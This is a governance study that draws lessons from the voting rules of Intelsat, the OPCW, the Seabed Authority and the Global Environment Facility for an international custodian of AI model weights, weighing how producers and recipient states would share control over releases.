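Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win any of them alone and would have scored 100 percent on the Banzhaf index. But 14 important matters, including the choice of satellites, budgets, large contracts, launches and charges, needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5, or 73.5 in all. If the governing committee had not decided within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for some of these matters, mainly those needed to get the first satellites into orbit.

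If the United States wanted to approve a contract for these satellites and all the Europeans opposed it, the support of Canada, Australia and Japan would give it 69.5 votes, four short of the 73.5 it needed. After 60 days it would need only 69.5, and the contract would pass. The Europeans could use the two months to bargain, but they could not block the contract permanently unless one of the other three joined them. They also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because the quorum was 69.5 too. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe.

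A proposal that the United States opposed could never pass, because everyone else together had 39 votes. New members could not change this, since their quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. Those quotas reduced existing members' shares in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

New members did weaken Europe's position, though. Once they held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have shrunk to about 8.1 percent. Together, the two groups could have supplied the extra 12.5 percent that the United States needed, so it could have done without Europe's votes from the first day.

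To limit delay, a custodian could require two thirds of the votes for a release at first and a simple majority after three days. A producer's allies could then slow a release but would need half the votes to stop it. The rule should not apply to suspending a recipient, or a producer could win a suspension just by waiting.

### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the network without foreign technology or money. Forethought finds no serious pressure from other governments before Congress committed the country to an international system in 1962. The main motive was Cold War competition with the Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first man into space. A network that served poor countries would win the United States prestige and influence. The American telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but officials expected that system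 to serve mainly rich countries.

The United States also needed other states' cooperation. A satellite is of little use to a country without a ground station, so foreign governments had to build these stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed an international body, in which each state had one vote, to reserve the radio frequencies.

AI producers also depend on other states, but mostly on those in their supply chain. A company can sell a model in a country that has contributed nothing to it, so most recipient countries can offer a producer only their business and goodwill. That gives them less leverage than countries had when Intelsat's network needed their land and their votes on frequencies.

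In its position paper, the State Department expected American bargaining power to peak in the early years, before others had rockets. It also predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with each government separately, but the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", as a letter in the department's records shows. They got a promise of renegotiation and a limited say in the meantime.

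Developing countries took no part in these talks. American officials kept the matter out of the United Nations because they expected developing countries to demand one vote for each state. The limit of 17 percent on new members' quotas was in the text before most developing countries could join. Recipient states that waited for a custodian's founders to finish negotiating might find a similar limit in its charter.

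### Giving up the veto

The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent rules by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. Before the conference, American officials considered how much control they could keep. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal briefing paper, concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. It recommended asking for something in return for the veto, such as a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for a number of years.

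The Europeans wanted to prevent any one, two or three of the largest members from blocking or imposing a decision. Doyle and Miller thought the United States could accept a ban on vetoes by any two members, because it could almost always find two or more others unwilling to overrule it. They were also not worried about an assembly with one vote for each state, provided it had little power.

Developing states had more at stake in the formula for shares. Kuwait told the conference that fewer than ten countries would hold over two thirds of the shares if these depended only on use. This was a slight exaggeration, since its own projections for 1970 gave the top ten 65.7 percent. It proposed dividing 40 percent of the shares equally and the rest by use. With 65 members, the formula was:

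share = 40/65 + 0.6 × percentage of use

In INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait calculated that the United States, with 31.6 percent of projected use, would have had a share of 19.6 percent. A state that did not use the satellites would have had 0.62 percent, about 12 times the 0.05 percent minimum that the United States proposed. Every state with less than about 1.5 percent of use would have gained. The final agreement kept shares based on use, with only a small minimum.

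Members also disagreed over what counted as use. Canada's delegate recalled that if domestic calls had counted in 1964, the United States and Canada would have been entitled to about 99 percent of the investment. The final rules count most domestic traffic towards a member's investment but not its votes. Domestic calls count towards votes only if they cross the sea, foreign territory or an exceptional natural barrier. Votes based on the use of AI would raise the same problem, because counting every request that American and Chinese users send to their own countries' models would give the producers most of the votes.

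The talks took 27 months. According to Nixon's *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*, 73 of the 79 members approved the result, none opposed it and four abstained.

### The rules of 1973

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) divides power among three bodies.

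| Body | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One for each state | Amending the agreement; confirming the head; expelling a state |
| Meeting of Signatories | One for each signatory | General rules on access and charges; expelling a signatory |
| Board of Governors | By share of use, up to 40 percent | Running the satellites; budgets and contracts; appointing the head |

The signatories were the governments or telephone companies that invested in the satellites, and COMSAT was the American signatory. The agreement gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting, although Forethought describes these votes as weighted. Substantive decisions in both the Meeting and the Assembly require two thirds of those present and voting.

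The Board had about 20 governors for the largest investors and for groups that pooled their shares. Groups of at least five smaller signatories from the same region could have up to five more seats, however little they had invested.

If a governor's share exceeded 40 percent, the other governors divided the excess equally. If one governor had 52 percent and there were 24 others, each of the others would gain half a percentage point. That would hardly matter to a governor with 10 percent but would double the votes of one with half a percent.

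The Europeans got what they had asked for, but not through the cap alone. The United States would still have had a veto, because substantive decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes. But the Board could also pass a decision if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares. On a Board of 25, any 22 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block them. A two-thirds majority also had to include at least four governors, so three large members could not impose a decision.

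COMSAT received a six-year contract as manager, similar to what Doyle and Miller had suggested offering in exchange for the veto. When the contract ended, a Director General appointed by the Board and confirmed by the Assembly took over management. Until then, COMSAT both managed the satellites and cast the American votes. A custodian should avoid this combination, because a producer's company that ran the vault could obstruct a release even after losing the vote.

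Shares followed use, so the American share could fall without anyone's permission. By 1996 it was 19 percent, still the largest, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block any change that would reduce its share.

### What developing states gained

By the mid-1980s Intelsat had 110 members, served 170 countries and territories, and charged about one-twentieth of its 1965 rates, adjusted for inflation. These figures come from *INTELSAT*, a defence of the organisation by Pelton, one of its officials. Better technology would have cut costs under almost any rules. But Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same service. Forethought notes that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they therefore fell in poor ones too.

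Developing states had less say in daily business, because the Board decided on satellites and contracts. Their votes counted for more on the rules, since as a majority of the members they could influence the general principles for charges and stop the Assembly from expelling one of them. The Board could suspend a signatory that broke its obligations, but if it recommended expulsion and the Meeting of Signatories refused, the suspension ended. A custodian could adopt this check by letting its board suspend a recipient for only a few weeks unless an assembly of all members confirmed the decision.

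The voting rules could not keep the United States committed to Intelsat. In the 1980s the United States moved towards approving private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Pelton reports that more than 70 countries sent letters or diplomatic notes of concern. The agreement required a member to consult the Assembly about a separate international system, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to support a network for poor countries, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

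A producer might similarly lose interest in a custodian and send its best models elsewhere. If votes were tied to current deposits, the producer would at least lose its influence when it did so. An Intelsat member could also leave on three months' notice, so a custodian's charter should say that models already in the vault stay there when their producer leaves.

### The value and the risk of a fixed date

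The promise of a renegotiation let the founders start quickly, because they did not have to settle the permanent rules before anyone knew how well the system would work. They signed the first agreement two years after Congress passed its law, launched a satellite the next year and reached global coverage in 1969.

But the date applied to the negotiation, not to American control. The members aimed to have new rules in force by 1 January 1970 but missed this by more than three years, and the United States kept its majority under the old rules until then. It had also made the early decision it cared about most, the type of satellite. A custodian's early decisions, such as the location of the vault, might be just as hard to reverse.

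Delay favoured the other members of Intelsat, because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought points out that a leader in AI might gain ground instead, and it would then have less reason to make concessions at the second conference. Recipients should therefore use the first charter to set the default that applies if that conference misses its deadline. A producer's extra votes could expire like founders' seats, dropping from half of the total to a fixed lower share after five years, so that a missed deadline would favour the recipients.

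### Intelsat's rules on a custodian's board

Intelsat's formula suited the United States, which was its largest customer as well as its technological leader. In a custodian, votes in proportion to use would leave producers with almost no votes. A producer would have no need to borrow its own models, and in a quiet year no recipient would use them either. Producers would therefore probably insist that contributions count toward votes.

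If votes followed computing capacity instead, the United States would have about 75 percent and China about 15 percent. On a board of 25 governors, the 40 percent cap would move 35 points from the United States to the other 24 governors, or about 1.5 points each. The two producers would together still have about 56.5 percent. If the other 23 governors had equal shares, the producers would need only six of them to suspend a recipient or withhold a model. The cap would therefore need to be combined with a limit on the producers' joint votes.

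The 1973 rules do better on the first test, since the two producers could not stop a release, either alone or together. But the United States and any three governors could. If the custodian's board deadlocked, the weights would stay locked, whereas Intelsat's satellites kept carrying calls when its Board disagreed about the next contract. Even if release were automatic, recipients would have to keep 18 of the 23 other governors united to prevent the producers from stopping it.

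Under Intelsat's amendment rules, recipients would have more protection against changes to the charter. Two thirds of the states voting in the Assembly had to approve an amendment, so more than a third could block it. The amendment then needed ratification either by two thirds of the states holding two thirds of the shares, or by 85 percent of the states regardless of their shares. By the second route, 94 of 110 members could change the rules without the largest investor. The IMF's 85 percent threshold is based on votes rather than the number of states. Intelsat's amendments also had to take effect within 18 months of the Assembly's approval, so they could not remain pending for decades like the IAEA's. The Assembly had to confirm the head of the organization, but the Board could dismiss the head for cause on its own.

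The United States accepted these rules while it still led the technology, but only after holding a majority for about seven years. The Soviet Union set up a smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, while China joined Intelsat in 1977. A custodian would need both of today's AI producers to join, and giving either one the majority the United States had in 1964 would deter the other.

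## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: one vote for each state

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives each member state one vote in every body on which that state sits. Intelsat also gave each state one vote, but not in the body that ran the satellites. Since 1997 the OPCW has checked that its members, now 193 states, destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Members pay according to the United Nations scale, under which the United States owes about 22 percent of the budget and the poorest states about 0.001 percent each.

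In 2002 the United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, got the organisation's head dismissed even though each member state had one vote. Equal votes might therefore not protect recipient states from a custodian run by its largest contributor.

### Two bodies that count votes differently

The Conference of the States Parties includes every member and normally meets once a year. It adopts the budget, elects the smaller Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours. The proposal then needs two thirds of the members present and voting, not counting those who abstain.

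The Executive Council has 41 members, who serve for two years.

| Region | Seats | Seats tied to chemical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide matters of substance. Any 14 members can therefore block a decision by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

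The 16 industry seats should go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries in each region, as determined by published data. This criterion is easier to apply than the IAEA's "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", because the Convention specifies what evidence to use. It is also looser, since each regional group chooses its own members and may consider "other regional factors". If a custodian ranked AI industries within each region in the same way, most of the reserved seats would go to states that build no frontier models, and no state would get more than one.

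### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General. In May 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term, due to last until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering war. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he recalled that his plans "caused an uproar in Washington". But some complaints about his management began before the American campaign. Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, shows that Britain and other large contributors objected to his cuts to inspections in February 2001 and pressed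 him on financial controls that April.

The campaign to remove Bustani lasted almost three months, according to Brugger (2002). In letters reproduced in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), Bustani wrote that American officials asked Brazil to recall him, then told him to resign, and threatened to withhold the US contribution if he stayed. The Sun Journal also reports that the US delegation had suggested it would withhold the money, and that members feared the OPCW might collapse.

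The United States first put a motion of no confidence to the Council, but the motion failed. It then called a special session of the Conference, which required the support of a third of the members.

| | Council, March 2002 | Conference, April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Votes needed under the other body's rule | 15 | 97 |

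Each vote would have had the opposite result under the other body's voting rule. The Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, although the 48 were only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. He had warned governments three weeks earlier that abstaining would help the motion. He would have kept his job if 18 of the abstainers had voted no.

The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each state voted. Most of the votes to dismiss Bustani came from European states and other American allies. No Latin American state voted for the dismissal. Only two African states voted for it, and none voted against it. Perhaps many governments disliked the campaign but did not want to quarrel with the United States, or did not think Bustani worth saving.

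Another 13 states attended but were not counted in the vote, probably because they owed too much in dues. A member loses its vote once it owes two full years' dues. A poor state can reach that limit by owing a few thousand dollars, whereas the United States could withhold its dues, a fifth of the budget, for more than a year and still vote.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges wrote that the Conference had dismissed him at the "insistent request" of the United States and for "extremely vague" reasons. They held that members could not dismiss the head at will, because this would expose officials to political pressure. A dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, but only if the head could first present a defence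 to an independent body. The judges did not rule on the alleged threat to withhold money.

The judges set the dismissal aside and ordered the organisation to pay Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros. He had not asked for his job back, and the members had appointed his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, a year before the ruling, so the United States still got the change of leadership it wanted.

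A custodian's head who released a model against a producer's wishes could face the same kind of campaign. The charter should require a vote of two thirds of all members to dismiss the head, and keep the head in office until an independent tribunal has found misconduct. It could also require members to pay their contributions a year or two in advance, so that no contributor could threaten to close the custodian within weeks.

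### Can a contributor buy votes?

Members do not always give in to financial pressure. In 2011 the United Nations' cultural agency, UNESCO, where each state also has one vote, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States then stopped paying its 22 percent of the budget, as American law required. UNESCO had to cut its spending, but Palestine remained a member. The United States lost its vote two years later for not paying.

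A rich state can also put pressure on voters one at a time. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received during and outside their terms as temporary members of the UN Security Council, from 1946 to 2001. American aid was 59 percent higher during a country's term, a typical gain of about $16 million a year. The gain rose to about $45 million in the years when newspapers covered the Council most.

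Aid rose when a country joined the Council and fell when it left, so lasting friendship with the United States or slow changes in its need for aid cannot easily explain the pattern. But the study did not measure votes, and some of these countries might have voted with the United States anyway.

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) examined votes directly in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. The General Assembly is a closer match for the OPCW because every state has a vote there. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, especially if the aid came as grants or general budget support. The researchers found no comparable pattern for other large donors. They tried to rule out the possibility that the United States was giving more aid to countries that were already friendly to it, but this is hard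 to do with certainty.

Both studies concern one donor, mostly during the Cold War, and a single vote matters more on a Security Council of 15 than on a larger board. Still, if a custodian's board used the OPCW Council's rules, a producer could block a release by persuading only 13 other members to vote no or abstain. At $16 million each, their support would cost about $200 million a year, which a producer could easily afford. This estimate is crude because the study's figure is average extra aid, not the price of a vote.

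After a general cut-off, a producer could also restore access for 13 board members if they abstained on everyone else's requests, which would cost it less than aid. A reversed vote would make this much harder, because the producer would need 27 other states to vote openly to stop the release, instead of 13 to abstain.

A secret ballot would also help, because a producer could not check whether a state had voted as promised. But the producer could still pay states to stay away, and citizens could not see how their government had voted.

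### When the majority overrides a powerful member

Equal votes can also leave a powerful state on the losing side. Until 2018, OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but generally not who. A joint team with the United Nations had identified the attackers in Syria, but in November 2017 Russia ended the team's work with a Security Council veto. Britain then took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those responsible.

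Russia objected that this change rewrote the Convention. A single no vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, but the majority treated the change as an ordinary decision, which needed only two thirds of the votes cast. A custodian's assembly could similarly decide that withholding a new version of a model counts as a cut-off, even if the producers had never agreed to this. Recipients would welcome the decision, but producers would probably demand a charter that defines a cut-off precisely and lets a court settle disputes about its meaning.

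In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. As in 2002 and 2018, fewer than half of all members voted yes. The government responsible fell in December 2024, but the Council did not restore Syria's rights until 9 July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the Council decided by consensus. A custodian could avoid such a long wait by making every suspension expire after a few months unless the members renewed it.

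Russia has also lost its place on the Council. The Eastern European states used to agree among themselves on who would fill their seats. When they cannot agree, the whole Conference votes by secret ballot. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, from the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW, explains this for 2025.

| Election | Winners of the contested seats | Votes for Russia |
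|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Fewest of four candidates |
| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

The 2023 defeat left Russia off the Council for the first time in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). The 2024 figures come from TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* and from 112.ua. The 2025 figures come from TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The figures for the latest vote, on 24 November, come from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform (2026).

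Russia probably has the largest chemical industry in its region, but the words "as a rule" did not entitle it to the industry seat. After the latest vote, its ambassador complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council, as Telyashev (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The arithmetic is plausible because the two European groups have 15 seats, and without neutral Switzerland they would still have the 14 needed to block a decision. A working group on the election rules could not agree on any recommendation in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), and the Conference gave it another year.

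Many members think Russia deserved to lose these elections, since Ukraine and others accuse it of using banned chemicals in the war. Even so, an AI producer would notice that the members kept a major power off the Council four times in a row. Russia has stayed in the OPCW and still votes in the Conference, and the Convention does not allow the other members to expel it. But a producer that lost its place on a custodian's board could stop depositing models.

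### The case for equal votes

The legal argument for equal votes is that states are equal under international law, whatever their wealth or power. Each state also has one vote in the UN General Assembly and in the assembly of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. A recipient joining a custodian with equal votes would not have to formally accept that its interests counted for less.

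With equal votes, no state can block an ordinary decision alone, and small states can win by voting together. Members do not have to agree on a formula for weighting votes. The IMF's members have argued for years over theirs, and the IAEA never settled how to measure technical advancement. The balance of power also would not change if one company suddenly built a much better model.

Critics answer that giving each state one vote represents people unequally. The smallest two thirds of the UN's members have less than a tenth of the world's population, yet they could outvote all the others. Producers would add that these states would risk little of their own by releasing somebody else's model. These are good reasons to limit a majority's power, but they do not justify giving a producer control over release.

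### The OPCW's rules on a custodian's board

On a 41-seat board with the OPCW's regional shares, the United States and China together would have only two of the 14 votes needed to block a release. But the United States could block one with the support of nearly all the Western and Eastern European members.

Recipients would struggle to win a vote for release. Africa, Asia and Latin America together have 26 seats, two short of the 28 required, and some of Asia's seats would probably go to China, Japan and South Korea. Recipients would find it much easier to defeat an attempt to stop an automatic release, because that takes only 14 votes and Africa and Latin America alone have 16. Fourteen votes could also prevent the board from suspending a recipient.

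If the Council deadlocked over a release, the weights would stay locked. The Conference handles disagreement better, because its chair can postpone a vote for only a day. It can also adopt a budget without consensus, as it did in 2019, according to CBW Events' *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership* (2019). An assembly that met once a year would still be too slow to deal with a cut-off, so a custodian's members would need a way to vote remotely at short notice.

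Recipients could defeat any amendment they disliked, but so could a single producer. This rule suits a few basic guarantees, such as the right to a release, but would make the rest of the charter too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. The Council recommends a candidate for head of the organisation, and the Conference decides. In 2025 the Council recommended one of 11 candidates, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW's *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), and the Conference appointed her by acclamation. Dismissal is the weak point, because in 2002 it took fewer votes than the appointment process was meant to require.

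The United States, Russia and China all joined the OPCW with one vote each, so powerful states will sometimes accept equality. In return, inspectors could visit their rivals' factories as well as their own. The Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Recipients could similarly agree to buy frontier AI only from companies that deposit their models with the custodian. This would work only if enough large markets took part, and a producer would probably still want a guaranteed seat on the board, because Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023.

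## The Seabed Authority and the Global Environment Facility: separate majorities for opposing groups

A board can protect a minority of powerful states without giving any of them extra votes or a permanent seat by dividing its members into groups with opposing interests and letting each group block a decision that most of the group opposes. The International Seabed Authority does this with states that want to mine the deep sea, states that buy the metals, and states that mine the same metals on land. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, requires two separate majorities, one counted by member state and the other by money contributed. A custodian could use either rule to protect recipients and producers from each other, but each group that can block a decision makes deadlock more likely.

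### Who sits on the Seabed Authority's Council

The Authority manages seabed minerals beyond any state's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares these minerals the common heritage of humankind, but few states have companies able to collect them, and nobody has yet mined them commercially. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 172 member states, plus the European Union and three others. Recipients of AI weights would have a weaker claim to the weights than these states have to the minerals, because no treaty calls a company's model common property.

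Each member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly. A decision of substance needs two thirds of the votes cast, including votes from a majority of the members attending the session. A Council of 36 members runs the Authority between sessions. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) sets out the Council's five groups.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
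|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B | 4 | The largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same metals from land | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
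| E | 18 | States chosen for regional balance | 14 developing states, Norway, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom |

Groups A, B and C each form a voting chamber. The developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth, which had 20 members in 2026. The other four states in group E belonged to no chamber.

### Three votes against 33

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. The International Seabed Authority (2025) has published these rules in a consolidated text of the Convention and a later agreement from 1994.

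If all 36 members vote, 13 can block a decision under the two-thirds rule. But France, Germany and South Korea could block it even if the other 33 members voted for it, because they make up a majority of the four-member investors' chamber. Developing states can also block a decision through their chamber, but it is much larger, so they need 11 votes. The United Kingdom, which has no chamber, would need 12 other states to vote with it.

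When a company or state applies to explore or mine, a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members, elected by the Council, first reviews its plan. If the Commission recommends approval, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council's voting members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two investor states could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

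Of the two organisations' rules, this is the most useful for a custodian. Suppose the custodian's staff found that a release condition was met, and the board could stop the release only with a majority in every chamber. Recipients could then protect the release if half of their own chamber supported it, however the producers voted. The board would have to decide within a few days instead of 60.

But the reversed vote applies only if the Commission recommends approval. If it recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the plan needs an ordinary yes vote, and three investors or three consumers can block it. A producer would therefore try to influence the custodian's technical staff or delay their report. The charter could treat a missing report as a recommendation to release.

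### What the industrial states got in 1994

The Council had no chambers under the original 1982 Convention. The most sensitive decisions needed consensus. Others needed three quarters or two thirds of the votes, so blocking one of these took at least ten votes. Western states now have eight seats, or nine with Japan, so with that allocation they could not have blocked a vote without help.

They also disliked the Convention's limit on how much nickel companies could take from the seabed, which was meant to protect countries that mined it on land. The Convention also provided for a review conference 15 years after commercial mining began. If that conference had not agreed on changes within five years, three quarters of the member states could have changed the system for everyone, including the states whose companies did the mining.

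The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. By the early 1990s nearly all the states that had ratified it were developing ones, and they might have to run a mining authority without most of the prospective miners. The UN Secretary-General held talks from 1990 to 1994 to persuade the other states to join. The preamble to the resulting agreement cites "market-oriented approaches" and a wish for universal participation.

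The 1994 Agreement created the chambers and removed the production limit and the review conference. It also gave the Council more power relative to the Assembly, where developing states have a large majority. The Assembly now sets general policy "in collaboration with the Council". Its decisions on budgets, and on anything else within the Council's powers, must be based on the Council's recommendations. If the Assembly disagrees with a recommendation, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

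The agreement also reserved a consumers' seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994. This was the United States, though the text does not name it.

In return, developing states got a chamber that can also block decisions, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and Russia all belong to the Authority today. But developing states had won most of what they wanted in 1982 and then had to give much of it back to get the miners to join. That should worry recipients, who might be tempted to write a custodian's charter without the producers and wait for them to join. A producer that stayed outside could bargain in the same way, and it would have more leverage, because others could at least mine the seabed, while the producer would control its own weights.

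### The United States licenses its own miners

The United States sat among the consumers only as a provisional member, until 1998. It never became a full member, because the Senate has never voted on the Convention. Some senators object to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue, and a voting rule can't resolve that objection. Italy still promises to give up its seat if the United States joins, most recently in the election of 31 July 2026 recorded by the International Seabed Authority (2026).

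The United States has its own law, passed in 1980, under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to mine in international waters. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (24 April 2025) told officials to speed up these licences. It described seabed minerals as a national security interest and mentioned countering China's influence over them. It also asked for a report on whether an international scheme to share the benefits was feasible.

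The Canadian firm The Metals Company had announced a month earlier that it would apply through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA adopted a combined procedure for exploration licences and mining permits. According to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the subsidiary filed a combined application in March that met the information requirements, with a public hearing to follow on 13 October. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September over the agency's certification of an exploration application from the company. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).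 The exploration leases described in Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) are separate, because they cover American waters.

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still complying with its exploration contracts, some of which cover the same areas. Two of the company's subsidiaries then brought a case against the Authority before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled on 18 July 2026 that the inquiry could continue if it respected their right to a fair procedure.

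That same month the Council extended one subsidiary's contract by five years because it had met the criteria for renewal. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that some Council members criticised the extension. The company can now pursue the same minerals through both the Authority and the US government.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the Assembly is still considering whether to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on the legal questions. An opinion might discourage banks and buyers from dealing with the company, but it could not revoke an American permit.

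The Authority's slowness probably helped push the company out. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to finish them. Talks resume in March 2027. Contractors have been spending less than they planned, and they told the Authority's experts that the missing rules were the reason.

This delay comes from the Convention's requirement that the Council adopt mining rules by consensus, not from the chambers. One formal objection is enough to stop the rules. If a member objects, a committee of up to nine members has 14 days to find a compromise, but the objector does not have to accept it. By the end of July 2026, 46 states wanted a moratorium or pause on mining, and for them the lack of rules is a good result.

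The 1994 Agreement contains a remedy for delay. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining plan can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider an application. Nauru made this demand in 2021 and the deadline passed in 2023, but nobody has tested the remedy because the company applied to the US government instead. A two-year deadline would be useless for a custodian, so its release rules would have to be complete before the first deposit.

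### The Global Environment Facility counts states and money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, where votes depend largely on money, as they do at the IMF. Developing states wanted a system closer to the United Nations', with one vote per state. In April 1992 the participants agreed to change the structure, and in 1994 they settled on a rule that uses both methods.

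The GEF's Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It normally decides by consensus. In a formal vote, a proposal needs a double majority, meaning the support of 60 percent of the participating states and of states that have given 60 percent of all contributions.

Suppose that, of 100 participants, 20 are donors who gave 95 percent of the money and 80 are recipients who gave the other 5 percent. The table shows two invented proposals.

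| Proposal | States in favour | Share of states | Share of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler rules for receiving grants | All 80 recipients and 5 small donors that gave 10 percent | 85% | 15% | Fails |
| Stricter audits of recipients | All 20 donors and 30 recipients that gave 2 percent | 50% | 97% | Fails |

The recipients need the donors' consent to spend donor money, and the donors can't impose conditions that most recipients reject. Either side can block the other with just over 40 percent on its own measure. In this example, that means 41 of the 80 recipients, or a few large donors.

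A GEF Council member who represents several states can cast their votes separately, so a small state does not lose its vote to a larger partner, as Armenia does at the IMF. In a custodian, this rule would suit recipients that had to share a seat with a supply-chain state. But the GEF also counts contributions cumulatively, so a donor that stops paying keeps the voting weight of its past payments. Under a similar rule, a producer could stop depositing models with the custodian and still block decisions for years.

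The double majority would work badly for a custodian if release needed a yes vote. If contributions were measured in computing power, the United States would far exceed the 40 percent needed to block, so it could stop any release even if every other state voted for it. If the board instead had to vote to stop a release, the United States could meet the 60 percent test for contributions by itself but would still need 60 percent of the states. In a custodian with 100 members, 41 recipients could defeat a vote to stop the release.

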